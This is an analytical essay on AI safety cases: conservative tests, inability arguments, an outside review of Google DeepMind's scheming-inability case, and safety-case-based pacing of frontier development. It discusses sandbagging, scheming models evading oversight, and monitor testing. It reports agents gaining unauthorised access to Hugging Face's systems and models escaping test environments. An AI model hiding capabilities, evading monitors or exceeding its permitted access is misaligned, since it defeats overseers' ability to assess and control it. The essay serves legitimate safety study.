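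Barrett and colleagues recommend challengers both inside and outside the company. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer, whose bias does little harm because the prosecutor is biased the other way. They also cite a case in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. One of the people involved thought the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

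The comparison with a court is a little optimistic because an outside challenger, unlike a prosecutor, may depend on the party being challenged for both pay and access to the evidence. The developer also writes the official list of doubts. Gohar and colleagues warn in *Defeater Cards* of "defeater hacking", in which a developer fills the list with minor doubts that are easy to answer and leaves out the serious ones.

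As a check, the outsiders could write their own list of doubts before they see the developer's. If they think of 20 serious doubts and the developer recorded only five of them, the developer has probably missed or left out many others. A large overlap would be more reassuring, although both groups could still have overlooked the same fault.

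## When can a generous assumption support a safety claim?

A developer that wants to satisfy outside challengers can run a test whose assumptions favor the hazard instead of the safety claim. If the harm doesn't occur even then, it is unlikely to occur in ordinary use, where conditions favor the hazard less. This inference also relies on monotonicity, meaning that a pass under harsh conditions carries over to milder ones. In this kind of test, a failure is less informative than a pass, because ordinary use may never be so harsh.

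The health company could test its dose-checking program by training a version of the assistant to recommend overdoses and sending 1,000 of that version's dangerous answers to the program. If the program blocks them all, then by the rule of three it misses at most about 0.3% of such answers. If the ordinary assistant gives dangerous advice 5% of the time, at most about 0.015% of its answers will be both dangerous and unblocked.

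That figure is reliable only if the overdoses in the test are at least as hard to catch as ordinary ones. A program can easily block a recommendation to take 100 tablets. An ordinary mistake may be subtler, such as recommending the maximum dose of a painkiller to someone who is already taking a cold remedy that contains it. The special training increases the hazard by making overdoses more frequent, but it could also bias the test towards the safety claim by making them more obvious.

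### Conservative calculations in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have long relied on tests of this kind, mostly by calculation. One accident they analyse is a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor core. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel, so emergency pumps have to cool it. Under rules that American regulators adopted in the early 1970s, plant owners had to show by calculation that the metal cladding around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). They had to assume that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power and that decay heat was 20% above the standard figure.

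Both assumptions make the calculated temperature higher. If the calculation gave a peak of 1,150°C, the owner had good reason to think the real peak would be lower. A calculated peak of 1,250°C would have kept the plant from getting its licence, but it wouldn't have shown that the fuel would overheat in a real accident.

Engineers had to work out separately for each claim which assumption was conservative. Steam from the broken pipe raises the pressure inside the containment building. To check that the building won't burst, they should assume the pressure is high. But high pressure also helps water refill the core, so to check that the fuel stays cool, they should assume it is low.

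Combining pessimistic assumptions also had drawbacks. The result described an accident that nobody expected, and it could force owners to run a plant below the power it could safely produce. Experiments gradually improved engineers' understanding of these accidents, and in 1988 American regulators began to accept best-estimate calculations, which use realistic values, as long as the owner also estimated the uncertainty and showed that the plant would very probably stay within the limits. Owners could still use the conservative method.

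A common way to estimate the uncertainty uses the same mathematics as a clean test record. Engineers give each uncertain input a range of possible values, draw one value for each input at random and run the simulation. They do this 59 times and take the highest temperature. If more than 5% of all possible runs would exceed some temperature, the chance that none of the 59 does is less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. They can therefore be 95% confident that at least 95% of possible runs would stay at or below their highest result. However, if they make the range for an important input too narrow, the result will be biased in favour of the claim, and the bias won't be obvious.

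Both methods need a model that predicts how the plant will behave. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases depend on this predictability, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it. An engineer can calculate how much hotter the fuel gets with more decay heat. AI developers usually can't calculate what a model would do with better tools or more training, so they have to provide these and see what happens.

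### How an inability argument works

In AI safety, the main argument of this kind is the inability argument, that a model can't do what the harm requires. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set one out in detail for cyberattacks. Several of them worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that has since become the AI Security Institute. Their argument has five main steps:

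1. The developer lists ways in which someone could use the model to do harm. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, someone with no expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
2. The developer selects the easiest of these, meaning those that require the least sophisticated capabilities.
3. Testers choose proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the harmful ones. For cyberattacks, these are exercises in which the player has to find a piece of text hidden in a practice system.
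4. They set a threshold by finding out how well people with different levels of skill do on the same tasks without AI.
5. They test the model. If it can't raise an amateur's performance to the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity, they conclude that it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of this kind.

The second step assumes that a model that can't do easy tasks can't do hard ones either. This usually holds for people, but less reliably for AI models, which can fail questions that most people find easy while solving difficult mathematical problems. A model that fails the easiest attack because of some odd weakness might still be able to help with a harder one. Testing a few harder tasks as well would help catch such cases with little extra work.

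Failing the proxy tasks must imply that the model is unable to do real harm. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead testers to choose tasks on which the model does badly. A task can also seem rigorous when it is too hard. If testers require the model to carry out a whole attack alone, but a real attacker could do half the work, the model may fail the test and still be dangerous.

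The testers also have to be about as inventive as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues accept that testers will always miss some strategies. To argue that the testers have missed few that matter, a developer has to identify who might attack, what resources they have and how determined they are. A government, for example, might have private data on security weaknesses that it could use to train the model further.

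The model also has to remain incapable for as long as the developer's claim lasts. It may become more capable by learning from its users or working with better software. A developer that keeps control of the model's weights can repeat the tests and withdraw the model. Once the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model, so the original argument has to allow for later improvements.

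### How weak elicitation reverses the test

Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full capability in a test. Suppose apprentices solve 40% of the proxy tasks without AI. Testers give the model each task once, in plain words, and it solves 25%. With suitable tools, several attempts and extra training, it would have solved 45%.

The test favours the claim, because the developer tested a weaker system than a capable attacker would have. The developer might still call the test conservative because it removed the model's safeguards. Unless the developer also reports how hard it tried to raise the score, reviewers can't tell from the 25% score that anything is wrong.

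The loss of evidence can be large. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the dangerous capability, and the test has a 1% chance of wrongly finding it in a model that lacks it. If full elicitation would reveal the capability in 95% of models that have it, a low score should make the developer about 95% confident that the model is incapable. If weak elicitation would reveal it in only 30%, that confidence should be only about 59%. The health company gained exactly this much confidence when its assistant passed the best-case test, because that test also had a 70% chance of missing the danger.

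The amount of elicitation needed depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues think modest effort may be enough if the concern is amateur attackers. For sophisticated attackers, they recommend that testers keep improving the prompts, tools and training until the model's remaining failures seem to reflect a real lack of ability and further work brings little benefit.

Clymer and colleagues think the best way to look for hidden capabilities is to train the model on human demonstrations. If the model still fails the proxy tasks afterwards, that is strong evidence that it can't do them, at least in the way people did. Reinforcement learning gives weaker evidence when it fails, because it can only strengthen behaviour the model already produces, and a model that never solves the task gets no reward to learn from.

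Training on demonstrations can also miss a capability. The testers may provide too few examples, or the model may be able to do the task only by a different method from the one demonstrated. A sufficiently advanced model might resist the training to hide what it can do.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in a test. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of it. Developers now have to consider it in their reports. For example, Google DeepMind's safety report on one of its latest models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), has a section on evaluation awareness and sandbagging.

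Developers can allow for imperfect elicitation by leaving a margin of safety. If the threshold is 40% and the model's best score is 5%, the conclusion is wrong only if testers missed at least 35 percentage points of improvement. Testers can estimate how much they tend to miss by using a positive control, such as a model trained to conceal the capability. Leaving a margin is easy for a weak model, but Clymer and colleagues expect that any system able to automate half of people's cognitive work would have some of the dangerous capabilities, so inability arguments should stop working as models improve.

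### An outside review of a published case

In *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) made an inability argument about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. They argued that a misaligned model working inside the company would need two abilities to cause severe harm. It would need to get around oversight as well as the most skilled people could (stealth), and it would need at least a basic ability to work out facts about its own circumstances and use them (situational awareness). Because harm would require both, showing that a model lacked either would be enough to show that it could not cause such harm.

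"Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness" describes five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly enough on them for the paper to conclude that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming. The paper allows for the possibility that the model is misaligned, which would make harm more likely. However, it also assumes that the company would oversee AI at least as well as it oversees its employees. It acknowledges that this might be wrong, for example if AI produced more code than people could review carefully.

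Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the argument from outside the company. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't influence one another. They then used Assurance 2.0, with its active search for defeaters, to check the logic and weigh the evidence. They also worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm and built three countercases. One of these attacked the evidence from the tests in six ways:

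- The model might have been sandbagging. The results would then show only the least it could do, and nobody had ruled this out.
- The tests of situational awareness were narrow. Nine of the eleven measured essentially the same ability, so there were really about three different tests. All of them took place in single sessions, although a model might learn about its situation over many.
- The tests of stealth provided less evidence than their number suggested. Only two of the five gave meaningful support to the claim, and two others gave weak evidence against it.
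- Testing a system from the outside can't provide enough assurance when failure could be catastrophic. In other industries, such systems typically have to show a probability of failure of around one in a billion.
- The tests measured what the model did, not what it knew. A model could be aware of its situation and not act on it.
- The researchers relied almost entirely on behavioural tests and did not argue that this one kind of evidence was enough. Safety engineers normally combine tests with formal analysis, operating experience and checks on how people designed the system.

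Narrow tests can provide much weaker evidence because they give fewer independent results. Suppose each independent result multiplies the odds of incapability by 1.4, as a pass does in the health assistant's best-case test. Eleven such results would multiply the odds by about 40, but three would multiply them by less than 3. The developer could get more independent results by writing more varied tests.

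Sandbagging is harder to deal with because, as in Santos-Grueiro's theorem, more tests of the same kind don't help. If 40% of models with the dangerous abilities would hide them in every test, low scores could raise the odds that a model is harmless by a factor of at most 2.5. Better elicitation could raise that limit. The concern that a model might have an ability without showing it is largely the same problem, so the two criticisms shouldn't count as independent.

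The demand for a failure rate of one in a billion applies to every AI model that people judge by tests alone. A developer would need about three billion independent tests without a failure to meet it, by the rule of three. This is a good reason not to base a decision about catastrophic harm on such tests, but it does little to show whether Google DeepMind chose its tests well.

The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code that sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. Nobody had to evade oversight in either case. The CrowdStrike example is better because the Knight Capital loss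 was below the $1 billion at which the reviewers defined severe harm. The CrowdStrike failure is a counterexample to the general claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Google DeepMind could reply that its oversight is stricter, but it would then need to describe that oversight and show how well it works.

The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities these tests measured, but only weak support for the broader claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in actual use. They concluded that the case had important gaps for a decision of this kind, though they thought the gaps reflected the state of the field more than a fault of Google DeepMind. They praised the company for publishing its argument and tests. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or had meant it only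 as research, and they held the case to the standard for a release. If it was only research, some of the missing documents matter less.

They recommend that developers state which decision a case supports and describe the whole system people will use, including its tools, memory and human overseers. Developers should publish how they designed each test, chose its threshold and looked for sandbagging. They should also say how long the case remains valid and what would invalidate it sooner. Where possible, outside reviewers should be able to run the tests themselves. Some details may have to stay confidential, but the developer should say they exist and explain their role in the argument.

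Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. It does not appear to have published a reply.

### Could a customer reuse the case?

A company that builds a product from another company's parts often relies on the supplier's safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried relying on Google DeepMind's argument in this way. They invented a firm, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people in factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Members of the team played the experts who prepared the safety case and the managers who had to decide.

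The supplier's argument did not fit RobotCorp's situation. It relied on oversight inside Google, which a customer who buys the model doesn't get. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that it was never a pure inability argument, because it depended partly on controls. Its harm threshold was also too high for RobotCorp, which could not accept a loss above $10 million or even a single death, whereas the review had taken severe harm to start at $1 billion. A model that can't cause a billion-dollar disaster might still be able to make a robot injure someone. The supplier's argument also had many unresolved defeaters.

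The team kept the inability argument as one branch of the safety case and added two others. In one, RobotCorp checks the agent's code before it enters the product. In the other, the robots have physical limits that no software can override. By the end, the team thought there was a strong case for removing the inability branch. They treated it as seriously flawed in their analysis but still counted it as support in the safety case, and many of the doubts that would have defeated it mattered much less to the other two branches.

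They had already withdrawn its assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people. Nobody had put a number on that assumption, so no measurement could count against it, and they wrote that "an argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case". Instead, they proposed measuring the proportion of planted harmful changes that the checks catch. They assumed an opponent who codes at least as well as the firm's best reviewer and knows the whole review process. Checks that catch enough of this opponent's changes should also be adequate against a weaker one.

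Removing the inability branch is likewise more generous to the hazard, because the firm then assumes that the agent can scheme. RobotCorp would accept at most a 1 in 40,000 chance of harm from scheming over three months. Suppose the agent is certain to attempt sabotage once in that time. The firm would meet its target if the checks missed 1 attempt in 100 and the physical limits failed to prevent harm in 1 of every 400 that got through. If it had counted the inability argument as making an attempt ten times less likely, weak evidence would have allowed it to use checks that missed 1 attempt in 10.

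The study is only a demonstration. RobotCorp is fictional, nobody built or tested the controls, and the team did not work out how the branches would meet the limit of 1 in 40,000 together. It also doesn't independently confirm the review, since Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both. But the mismatch in oversight and in the level of harm is clear from the supplier's argument, and other customers would face it too.

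Barrett and colleagues think that an inability argument with no assumptions about oversight would be very useful to customers, but they doubt that anyone will be able to make one for the most capable models for much longer. As evidence, they cite a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent showed stealth and situational awareness. Without such an argument, customers would have to rely on their own controls, and the study suggests that it is difficult to design these and show that they work.

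### When is a false assumption true enough?

Every safety case contains simplifications, so some of its assumptions will be false. The philosopher Catherine Elgin uses the term "felicitous falsehood" for an inaccurate description that helps people understand something. For example, physicists often ignore the size of gas molecules and the attraction between them, which makes it easier to see why heating a sealed container raises the pressure.

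Barrett and colleagues apply the idea to safety cases. They define a felicitous falsehood as a deliberate inaccuracy that reveals an important structure or risk and is true enough for the decision at hand. They distinguish it from a useful assumption, which people accept so they can continue reasoning and which may turn out to be true.

They looked for felicitous falsehoods in the argument that RobotCorp had inherited and found four candidates:

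- AI stealth is equivalent to human stealth.
- Oversight works as well on AI as on people.
- Situational awareness consists of exactly three components.
- A model without stealth and situational awareness can't cause unacceptable harm.

None of the four assumptions qualified. The assumption about oversight had already been replaced, and the team recorded the other three as defeaters because too little evidence supported them. The search was still useful because it brought out assumptions the team might otherwise have left unexamined.

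A best-case model can be true enough for one decision and not for another. In the earlier model of drug trials, effectiveness is efficacy multiplied by the proportion of exposures at which people are protected. Suppose a health service will buy only a drug that is at least 50% effective, and a researcher wrongly assumes that everyone takes it perfectly. If efficacy is 40%, correcting the assumption can only lower the estimate, so the health service should reject the drug either way. If efficacy is 90%, the drug meets the standard only if people are protected at 56% or more of their exposures, so the decision depends on the proportion that the researcher has assumed.

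A false assumption that favours a claim can still support it if the assumption is known to make too little difference to change the conclusion. Suppose a drug is 90% effective when used perfectly, and good records show that people are protected at 95% or more of their exposures. The drug is then at least 85.5% effective in practice. Assuming perfect use overstates its effectiveness by at most 4.5 percentage points, which is too little to change the decision to buy it.

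The health company could use the same reasoning. Suppose its assistant answers 1,000 clear questions with the right sheet attached and makes no dangerous errors, which implies an upper limit of about 0.3% on the rate of dangerous errors for such questions. Suppose its records also show that at most 0.5% of real questions are unclear, lack the right sheet or come from hostile users. Even if the assistant answered all of those dangerously, the total would be about 0.8%, below the company's tolerance of 1%. But if a third of patients leave out their weight, the worst-case total is at least a third, and the same test results can't support the safety claim.

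Google DeepMind's assumption that its staff would watch AI as effectively as they watch people lacked such a limit. The assumption might have been right, or only slightly wrong, but nobody had measured how far off it was or shown how far off it could be before the conclusion failed.

### What a pass under easy conditions is worth

Even without such a limit, a pass under conditions that favour the claim shows that a method can work. For example, a single success refutes the claim that no assistant can read a dose off a sheet. The developer also learns that any remaining problems come from the harder conditions the test left out, so the next tests should cover those.

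A pass can also make those tests worth paying for. Suppose the health assistant would earn the company $180,000 if it is safe, and a full set of tests that would settle the question costs $100,000. At 50% confidence that it is safe, the expected earnings are $90,000, so the company shouldn't pay for the tests. After the assistant passes the best-case test, confidence rises to about 59% and expected earnings to about $105,000, so the company should pay for them. That confidence would still be far too low to justify releasing the assistant.

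RobotCorp's managers ended up with a decision of this kind. They first asked whether to let the agent write the robots' software. Barrett and colleagues changed the question to whether the firm should pay to develop the controls and gather evidence about them, and left the decision about using the agent until later. For an early version of the case, they had checked that the main claim would follow if every assumption held and all the missing evidence turned out well. If the argument had failed even under such generous conditions, there would have been no reason to spend money on the evidence. A mistaken decision to fund the work would also be easier to undo, since the firm could stop at any time. The team still had not compared the cost of the controls with the time the agent would save, and RobotCorp would need that comparison before paying for them.

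## Should safety cases decide whether frontier AI development continues?

RobotCorp could stop work on its controls at any time and lose only what it had spent. A company that stops training a frontier model may also fall behind its competitors, so it has a strong reason to continue. In 2026 many people in the AI industry called for developers to "pace" their progress, which means slowing or stopping when safety requires it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety staff. In it, they credit Wang with coining the term and say that 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition that made it popular.

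One way to pace frontier AI development is to make it depend on safety cases. Westover (2026) describes and criticises this rule in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. To deploy a model, a company must argue convincingly that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company must halt development until it has addressed their concerns.

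### What would stop a training run?

Under that rule, no test result by itself forces the company to stop. The company has to stop if the auditors are unconvinced, whether because of a failed test, a gap in the argument or missing evidence. It could fail a test badly and still continue if it persuaded the auditors that the failure didn't matter.

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 apply earlier, during training. OpenAI wants developers to be required to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's summary for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the process. The safety case covers alignment training, monitoring and containment (keeping the model inside a secure environment). Someone from another team looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk independently, and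 writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

Giving several people a veto raises the chance of stopping both unsafe and safe runs. Suppose three leaders each have a 50% chance of vetoing an unsafe run and a 10% chance of vetoing a safe one. If they judge independently, at least one will veto 88% of unsafe runs and 27% of safe ones. In practice they read the same documents and work for the same company, so they will tend to miss the same problems.

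The vetoes are still a change from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, under which the company's leadership could reject an internal advisory group's recommendations on safeguards. The new guidelines require that auditors have enough access to check the safety case, but the company's own leaders hold the vetoes.

Affected training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. If someone finds a new problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, the company must immediately activate its plan for pausing all affected runs. This second requirement is close to a rule that a serious defeater stops the work before anyone knows whether the defeater is correct.

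The first trigger is weaker than it sounds, because staff can prevent the automatic pause by acknowledging the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a stricter rule that puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. When monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

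A failed test does not by itself set off any of these triggers. Suppose a monitoring program misses 30 of 100 planted attacks under the best possible conditions. Someone could raise this in the dissent report, a leader could veto the run because of it, or someone could treat it as a problem that invalidates the case. If none of these happened, training would continue. OpenAI's later proposal for the whole industry also leaves open whether a failed test would stop development. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds, but the company has not fixed the first threshold or said how to pass the check.

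### A perfect detector of dangerous releases

Westover tests safety-case-based pacing by imagining a company with a "magic box" that always correctly predicts whether deploying a given model in a given way would cause direct harm. The company follows the box's predictions and otherwise develops AI as fast as it can. Westover argues that this would still be a bad way to pace AI development.

One reason is theft. If a company built a model that was too dangerous to deploy, it might follow the advice in the box and keep the model on its own servers. But someone could steal the model, or the methods for making it, and deploy it anyway. Westover thinks AI companies' security is currently too weak to prevent this.

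Another reason is that the warning may come too late. Suppose models become dangerous to deploy at 100 points on some capability scale, and they gain five points a month. A company that needs four months to secure its systems and agree on a halt with its rivals has to start at 80 points to finish by 100. The box gives its first warning at 100, so capability reaches 120 by the time the halt takes effect.

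Westover adds that rivals have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now shows that it is serious. The rule would also discourage companies from releasing models or running tests in which the models might misbehave, so the public might know less about what the models can do.

The assumption of a perfect detector is very generous about accuracy, since any real assessment would make mistakes, but much less generous about scope, since the box considers only direct harm from deployment. A defender of safety cases could ask for a box that considers whether another six months of development would lead to harm, including through theft, and that box would give its warning in time. So the argument refutes the claim that checking releases is enough, but not the claim that developers should have to make a safety case for everything they do. Westover agrees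 that risk assessment is important and wants it to cover more than deployment.

The perfect box may not be the best case for stopping early. It blocks only dangerous models, while auditors who follow the actual rule would also block safe models that nobody can show to be safe. If developers stopped being able to make a convincing case at 75 points, strict auditors would halt development in time, but the perfect box would not. Westover lists as a lesser objection that the rule might also stop development for too long.

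Recent events support Westover's point about checks that apply only to releases. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was running an evaluation at the time, so a safety case for release would have come too late. UK AISI also warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development. OpenAI's September guidelines partly answer Westover's objection because they cover training and containment.

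### How much more evidence would a company need?

A forum post from early 2025 makes a different argument, that companies probably couldn't produce a strong enough safety case in time. The author estimates that if companies build AI within four years that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work, they have less than a 20% chance of making a "high-assurance" safety case for it. For example, such a case might show that a company has less than a 0.25% chance, over its lifetime, of causing an existential catastrophe such as human extinction.

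In the central step, the author imagines a case where the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on similar models all provide evidence against scheming, and gives this case about a 15% chance. Even then, the author might still put the chance that the model was scheming at 3%. To lower that to 0.25%, the company would need further evidence or safeguards with a likelihood ratio of 13 to 1.

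The exact figure is slightly lower. A probability of 3% means odds of 3 to 97, or about 0.0309. A probability of 0.25% means odds of 0.25 to 99.75, or about 0.0025. Dividing the first by the second gives 12.3.

A bigger problem is that the 3% is the chance that the model is scheming, while the 0.25% is the allowed chance of a catastrophe. If a scheming model would cause a catastrophe only half the time, the risk is 1.5%, and the company needs to reduce it by only a further factor of six. But the 0.25% also has to cover theft, misuse and every other model the company ever builds. If scheming by this model may use up only a tenth of that allowance, and would always cause a catastrophe, the company needs to reduce the risk by a factor of 120.

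The assumption about the evidence is generous, since the author thinks such favourable results are unlikely. The 3% is the author's own estimate rather than a generous assumption, and it depends heavily on how likely scheming seemed beforehand. Someone whose estimate was four times lower would start from 0.75% and need to reduce it only by a factor of three.

The argument also doesn't show that a company would fail under these conditions. The remaining reduction in risk could come from control, meaning safeguards that stop a scheming model from doing harm. The author gives a 40% chance that control could not cut risk tenfold without making the company uncompetitive, which leaves a 60% chance that it could. A tenfold cut would bring the risk from 3% to 0.3%, close to the target. The forecast is pessimistic because several conditions must all hold. If good evidence and good control are independent,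 the chance of getting both is about 9%. The company would also have to protect its models against the most determined efforts of the most capable governments, which the author doubts any company could do in four years.

The author makes more generous assumptions about help from earlier AI systems: AI triples the pace of safety work for a year, then multiplies it by ten for another year, and delays waste half the benefit. The gain is (2 + 9)/2, or 5.5 extra years of work, which the author rounds up to six. But most of that gain comes from the faster systems, and the company would first have to show that they weren't sabotaging the research. Using more capable AI for safety work may also increase the danger, much as the checker's extra computing power also went to the assistant.

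The argument assumes two harsh conditions, a four-year deadline and a 0.25% limit. It has little bearing on what companies could do in twenty years. If the limit were 5%, an estimate of 3% would already be low enough as far as scheming is concerned, although the difficulty with security would remain. The argument gives reason to doubt that companies will reach near-certainty on a short schedule, but weaker safety cases may still be possible.

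The author also expects that no company would pause alone for years, because it would fall behind the frontier. A relatively responsible company arguably shouldn't do so, since it could use its own models to reduce the risks from other developers' models. These objections are much weaker against a halt that governments impose on every developer, but the author considers such a halt unlikely and sets it aside.

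### Why ask for an argument at all?

Without a safety case, developers often have only test results to show. Buhl and colleagues argue that as models become more capable, it matters more that developers can explain why their systems are safe enough. A researcher who has to explain why 10,000 clean tests make a model safe is likely to notice that the model will handle a billion requests in use. A reviewer can also challenge a particular step in a written explanation, as the outside reviewers did when they pointed out that a company can cause severe harm without stealth.

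Safety cases also put the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the system best, controls most of the evidence and profits from the release. Missing evidence therefore counts against the developer. If critics instead had to prove that a model was dangerous, the developer could avoid a halt by running no tests.

Critics most often object that safety cases provide false assurance. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision already made. Westover expects the same from safety-case-based pacing because the pressure to continue is so strong. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) provides some evidence of that pressure. It reports that two employees raised the alarm months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments, and that executives wanted the tests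 to go ahead quickly so that the models would be ready on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

Feakins and colleagues answer that paper safety results from doing safety cases badly. They cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should collect evidence about risk instead of writing safety cases. They reply that a safety case is meant to collect such evidence, provided that the work starts with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired. This would give engineers many more chances to find faults while they are still easy to fix, but the engineers would still face their company's release deadlines. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving the company, thinks the problem is OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's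 *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

Outside auditors are the obvious remedy, and Singh notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised them access comparable to employees'. Korbak and colleagues urge OpenAI to keep this promise and worry that it may use their dismissal as a reason not to. But access may not be enough. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders currently can't confirm that the system they use is the one the auditors inspected. Makers of operating systems have partly solved this problem by giving each component a hash value, a short code that changes if anyone alters the component.

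Westover's other main objection is that auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If that is right, auditors will either stop all such models indefinitely or approve models they don't understand, depending on how strictly they apply the rule. They might also treat some companies more leniently than others.

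Feakins and colleagues regard the flexibility of safety cases as a strength, and object to proposals to turn them into fixed standards. Flexibility helps engineers look for hazards in an unfamiliar system, but it is less helpful in a rule for stopping work, because a company that faces an expensive halt will dispute every judgement.

One compromise is to keep the flexible argument but agree in advance on a few disqualifying failures. For example, a company might have to stop development if its monitoring program catches fewer than 95 of 100 planted attacks even with complete records and as much time as it needs. Best-case tests suit this role because a company that fails one has few excuses. Auditors would have to choose the attacks, since the company could otherwise choose easy ones. The tests would also have to be compulsory to meet Westover's concern that companies will avoid them.

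### Do engineers know what they are assuring?

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) doubts that the methods of safety engineering can yet be applied to very capable AI. Engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. If they draw it too tightly, they miss hazards they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. They then specify the conditions in which the system will operate. Long argues that with advanced AI these steps quickly run into unsolved problems in agent foundations, the study of what agents are and how they reason.

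It is hard to list the operating conditions of a system that can change them, as the Hugging Face incident illustrates. An engineer might have drawn the boundary around OpenAI's test environment, but the agents had considerable freedom to choose their methods and reached another company's systems.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) offers a partial reply. It applies three established safety methods to an AI coding agent working inside a frontier company, and takes each one as far as public information allows. This doesn't require first settling what an agent is. The methods identify hazardous scenarios that current frameworks don't address, and show what a company would have to disclose for the analysis to go further.

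However, finding some hazards is much easier than showing that there are no others. Long's objection is therefore more serious for a safety case that would allow a training run to continue than for a single finding that would stop one. For example, an auditor doesn't need a theory of agency to show, by planting attacks, that a monitoring program misses some of them.

### Who has to prove what after a failure?

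If a safety claim fails under best-case assumptions, that should sway even people who normally expect critics to prove that a system is dangerous, at least if the test is reliable. How far it should sway them depends on the chance of a false alarm and on how much harm it would do to wrongly stop development or wrongly continue it.

Suppose there is a 5% chance, before the test, that a training run is unsafe. As in the earlier example, the test catches 30% of unsafe systems and wrongly fails 1% of safe ones. A two-week pause would cost $100 million and would certainly remove the danger. The table shows the expected loss from continuing without a pause for two possible sizes of disaster. All the figures are invented.

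| Result of the best-case test | Chance that the run is unsafe | Expected loss if a disaster costs $1 billion | Expected loss if a disaster costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 3.6% | $36 million | $3.6 billion |
| Failure, with a marking program that raises false alarms 15% of the time | 12% | $124 million | $12 billion |
| Failure, with a 1% chance of a false alarm | 61% | $612 million | $61 billion |

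If a disaster would cost $1 billion, the pause is worthwhile whenever the chance that the run is unsafe exceeds 10%. The company should continue after a pass and stop after a reliable failure. After an unreliable failure, stopping is only slightly better than continuing.

If a disaster would cost $100 billion, the limit falls to 0.1%, and the company should pause in every row, even after a pass. It could justify continuing only with strong evidence that the risk was below 0.1%. When the possible harm is this large compared with the cost of a pause, comparing the two is enough to put the burden of proof on the developer, whatever the law says. The 0.1% limit assumes that a pause would certainly remove the danger. If the pause had only a one in ten chance of doing so, the limit would rise to 1%.

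After a reliable failure, passing a similar test shouldn't be enough to meet the developer's burden. The test misses 70% of unsafe systems, so one independent pass would lower the chance that the run is unsafe only from 61% to about 53%, and it would take eight to get below 10%. The developer would do better to find the cause of the failure or show that the test was faulty.

Even the reliable failure in the table has a 39% chance of being a false alarm, in which case the company wastes $100 million. It can reduce this cost by starting with a one-day pause, which costs about $7 million at the same rate. If the company can recognise 90% of false alarms within a day and needs the full two weeks for the rest, a false alarm costs about $16 million on average. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works in much the same way, except that staff investigate before they pause.

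The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of tests. If a company runs 100 independent tests during training, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, a safe run has a 63% chance of failing at least one. A rule that stops training after any failure would therefore stop most safe runs, unless a quick second check caught the false alarms.

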